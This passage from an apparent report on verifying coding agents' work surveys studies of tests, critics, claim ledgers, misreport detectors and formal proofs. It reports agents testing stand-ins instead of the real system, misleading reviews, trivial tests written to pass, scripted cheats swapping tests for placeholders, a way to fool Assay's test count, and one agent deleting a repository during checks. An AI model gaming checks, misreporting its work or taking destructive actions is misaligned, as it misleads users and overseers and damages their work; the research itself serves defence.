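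Stricter tests can reject correct patches. In *SWEPatchTest* (2026), the set-up that best detected wrong patches, with a score of 88.6%, accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Even good tests may cover too little. On SWE-bench Pro, tests written by GPT-5.6 raised that model's score from 61.6% to only 62.3%, while the benchmark's own tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that Pro issues often involve several behaviours, whereas each generated set of tests focuses on one.

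A before-and-after result is much stronger evidence if it reproduces the failure the user reported. This is easy to confirm for the database bug because the user had already supplied the error messages.

### Requiring a run of the real system

Agents often check something more convenient than the user's route through the software. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61 tasks in which a simulated user adds requirements and reports failures. In 75.3% of failed runs, the agent skipped a relevant check of the user's route or tested a helper function, stub or other substitute instead. Agents may have skipped the same checks in many successful runs, which the figure doesn't cover, so the figure doesn't show how many failures a mandatory check would have prevented.

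Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested such requirements by comparing 17 ways of getting agents to check their work. They used seven models and about 30 tasks from each of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of hard command-line tasks. One method was a standing instruction to run the finished work through its intended interface, inspect the output and fix any defects. Another blocked the agent from finishing and prompted it to keep working. A third used a separate low-cost model, the critic, which ran its own checks in the agent's workspace and reported its findings to the agent but couldn't edit anything.

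| Requirement | Gain on Terminal-Bench, in points | Gain on SWE-bench Verified, in points | Cost on each benchmark, relative to no requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | 3.3 | 3.9 | 1.08 and 0.94 times |
| Refusal to let the agent finish | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.60–1.76 and 1.48–1.56 times |
| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13–1.25 and 1.00–1.04 times |

The trial closest to a mandatory end-to-end check sent the agent a message when it tried to finish, instructing it to run and check its work. At best, this raised scores by 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 1.5 on SWE-bench Verified. In another format, the same request raised the Terminal-Bench score by 2.6 points and lowered the SWE-bench Verified score by 0.5. Each average covers roughly 600 attempts at only about 30 tasks, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

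The gains were small partly because an agent can obey the instruction without checking the right thing. On Terminal-Bench, agents ran a command within two turns of 90% to 97% of the reminders they received after an edit. But in a task to speed up a database query, DeepSeek V4 Flash confirmed that the output was unchanged and never checked whether the query was fast enough.

Checks can also damage the work. In a task to set up a repository that deploys its own code, Qwen3.7-Max deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which removed the script that triggers deployment. The agent tried to rebuild what it had deleted, but the run still failed. Kimi K2.7 Code failed the same task because it left test content in the branches that the server publishes. Both models had passed the task in runs without the requirement. An end-to-end check should therefore run on a disposable copy of the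 system where possible.

The critic probably did better because it started afresh. Qwen3.7-Max had translated a COBOL program into Python, and the translation passed the agent's own checks of valid and invalid transactions. The critic tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign, which the original format doesn't allow. The agent reproduced the problem and fixed it. In a separate trial on 18 visual tasks, such as games and data explorers, human raters preferred the versions made with a critic by a net 13 to 24 points. The standing instruction scored slightly lower than having no requirement.

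These trials measured whether agents solved tasks, not whether they reported their work accurately, and one can improve without the other. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents, more reviews were complete, but most of the incomplete ones were still misleading.

Slow and unreliable tests make any such rule hard to follow in practice. Suppose a project has 20 end-to-end tests, and each fails 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to the code, such as a slow network. A correct program will pass all 20 only 36% of the time. Developers often rerun failed tests, but this can hide real faults. If a fault makes a test fail four times out of five, the test still has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. An agent should therefore report every run, not just the last.

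Using an agent to operate the software doesn't remove this problem. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) notes that general-purpose agents that click through applications are often imprecise and expensive, and make errors of their own. Its system instead has a model write browser-automation code for each test. Users review the tests before the coding agent starts, so they can catch a misunderstanding before it affects both the program and its tests.

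### Claims that expire when the code changes

Even a good check goes out of date if the agent keeps editing the code. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, 11.4% of the requirements that had passed an earlier check failed a later one. Some of the AgentSWE reports that Wang and colleagues examined contained assurances about code that had never run in its final form.

Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, address this with a claim ledger, a signed list in which each claim expires when the relevant code changes. When an agent claims that tests pass, Assay records the command, its exit code and, where it can, the number of tests that ran. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the code that the claim covers and everything that code imports, directly or indirectly. The claim stays fresh only while

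recorded hash = current hash

Suppose a shop's order page imports the shipping module but not the newsletter module. An edit to the shipping module cancels the claim that the order page's tests pass, but an edit to the newsletter module does not.

Tiwari and colleagues compared Assay's rule with two simpler ones by simulating edits to four random modules in each of five public projects. Cancelling every claim after any edit is safe but means rechecking everything. Cancelling only the claims about the edited modules missed 23% to 68% of the claims that needed rechecking. Assay's rule required rechecking 7.9% of claims in one project and 81.9% in another, depending on how many modules relied on each other.

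Assay's rule missed no claims that needed rechecking in this comparison, because its own map of imports determined which claims those were. In practice, the rule can miss imports that a program chooses while running. It would also miss a change to an outside card service, since the shop's code would stay the same.

Assay can keep a change out of the project until each required claim has fresh evidence that an independent reviewer has accepted. In 12 scripted scenarios, it allowed all three honest changes and blocked all nine attempts to cheat. In one of the nine, the script broke the code, replaced the test that would have caught the error with a placeholder, and ran the real test command, which passed. A careless reviewer approved the result, but Assay blocked it because fewer tests had run than before.

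An agent could probably get around that rule by replacing deleted tests with the same number of trivial ones, because Assay counts tests without tracking which ones ran. The risk is realistic because *SWE-Cycle* (2026) found that models asked to handle an issue from start to finish often wrote trivial tests that passed. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that Assay checks whether evidence is plausible, not whether it is sufficient. They designed both the cheats and the defences, and no language model took part in the trial.

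*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) sets a stricter standard for agents that mark their work as "verified". The mark counts as supported only if code related to the task ran successfully on the delivered version in the real project. One of the paper's measures also excludes tests the agent wrote. Even then, the remaining tests might not expose the bug.

*ClaimReceipt* (2026) examined 12 claims about the results of agent evaluations. Neither transcripts nor ordinary signed receipts contained enough information to settle any of them, while receipts designed for the specific claims settled all 12. For a bug fix, this means deciding in advance what evidence each claim needs, as in the table, instead of saving everything.

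Relevant evidence can also be hard to find in a long session. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds a graph that links an agent's claims to the actions, files and checks behind them, so that a reviewer can trace a claim of "fixed" back to the evidence for it. A model infers these links, so some may be wrong. The paper applies the graph to two Codex sessions, which illustrate its use but don't establish that it helps reviewers catch more false claims.

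Pang and colleagues describe similar rules in daily use at MewDesign, which sells an AI design tool. The company's agents must tie approvals and evidence to an exact version of the code. MewDesign's deployment service had once accepted a request before the running software changed, so the agents must now confirm which version is running and whether it is healthy. Checking the version would have caught the server in Yang and colleagues' study that was healthy but still running old code.

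In records from three days in July 2026, five pull requests became eligible for a test release. Three went ahead, and the agents checked the running software each time. The other two stopped before merging. After one of these releases, a review led to a new version, and the system did not allow the old approval and test results to be reused. The company's own employees wrote the account and had no comparison group, so it shows that such rules are workable but not that they reduce false reports.

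### Checking the final message against the log

Someone still has to compare the report with the evidence, and a model can do much of this. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It reads the report and the earlier session log, picks out the claims it can check, and looks for the kinds of error the researchers had found in real sessions. It then gives a verdict on each claim, with evidence and reasons. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same records and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

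| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. Across the 2,356 claims, these rates imply that FaithDetector missed about 63 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 42 faithful ones, while the plain request missed about 195 and wrongly flagged about 78.

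In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged an agent's claim that `npm install` had created a package lock file, because the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The researchers had accepted the claim. The alarm would be reasonable under a strict rule, and listing the folder would quickly show whether the file exists. But a detector that requires a separate check of every routine side effect could produce so many warnings that developers stop reading them.

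The comparison doesn't show which part of FaithDetector made the difference, which may have been the list of known errors or just the instruction to check claims one by one. The reports came from the same collection as the cases the list was based on, although the researchers excluded the sessions they had used during development. Results could be worse for other agents. Yang and colleagues also warn that agents trained to satisfy the detector might learn to evade it.

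FaithDetector can find unsupported claims but can't supply the missing evidence. In the database session, it could have flagged that the log contained no evidence that the tables existed, but someone would still have had to start the server and check.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof is the strongest standard because it can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Someone states a property of the program, such as "for every order total of at least 50, the shipping fee is 0", in a formal language. A person or a model then writes a proof, and a separate program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows. The check doesn't depend on the author's confidence or honesty, so an agent can safely write the proof for its own code.

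Formally proving software correct has long taken too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Agents that write the proofs themselves could reduce this work.

Suppose an agent proves that single-threaded test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list, on any input up to a set size. This is far more than a test suite could establish, but the programs could still return wrong answers. The proof also doesn't cover inputs above the size limit, or applications that use the library from several threads or in ways the test programs don't.

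The stated property may also be the wrong one. If the shop's owner wanted free shipping only on orders of more than 50, an agent could prove the property above and still have built the wrong rule. The proof checker could not detect the misunderstanding, so a person has to confirm that the property matches the request. A property is often shorter than the code, so this is easier than reviewing the whole program.

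For the database bug, a valid proof could show that the initialization routine never causes a memory error, even in the version that created no tables. A useful proof would show that every table in the schema exists after the routine runs. It would need a formal description of how the database responds to SQL, and that description could be wrong in the same way as a mock. The proof also wouldn't cover the server's settings or show which version was running, so someone would still need to restart the server and check that the errors had gone.
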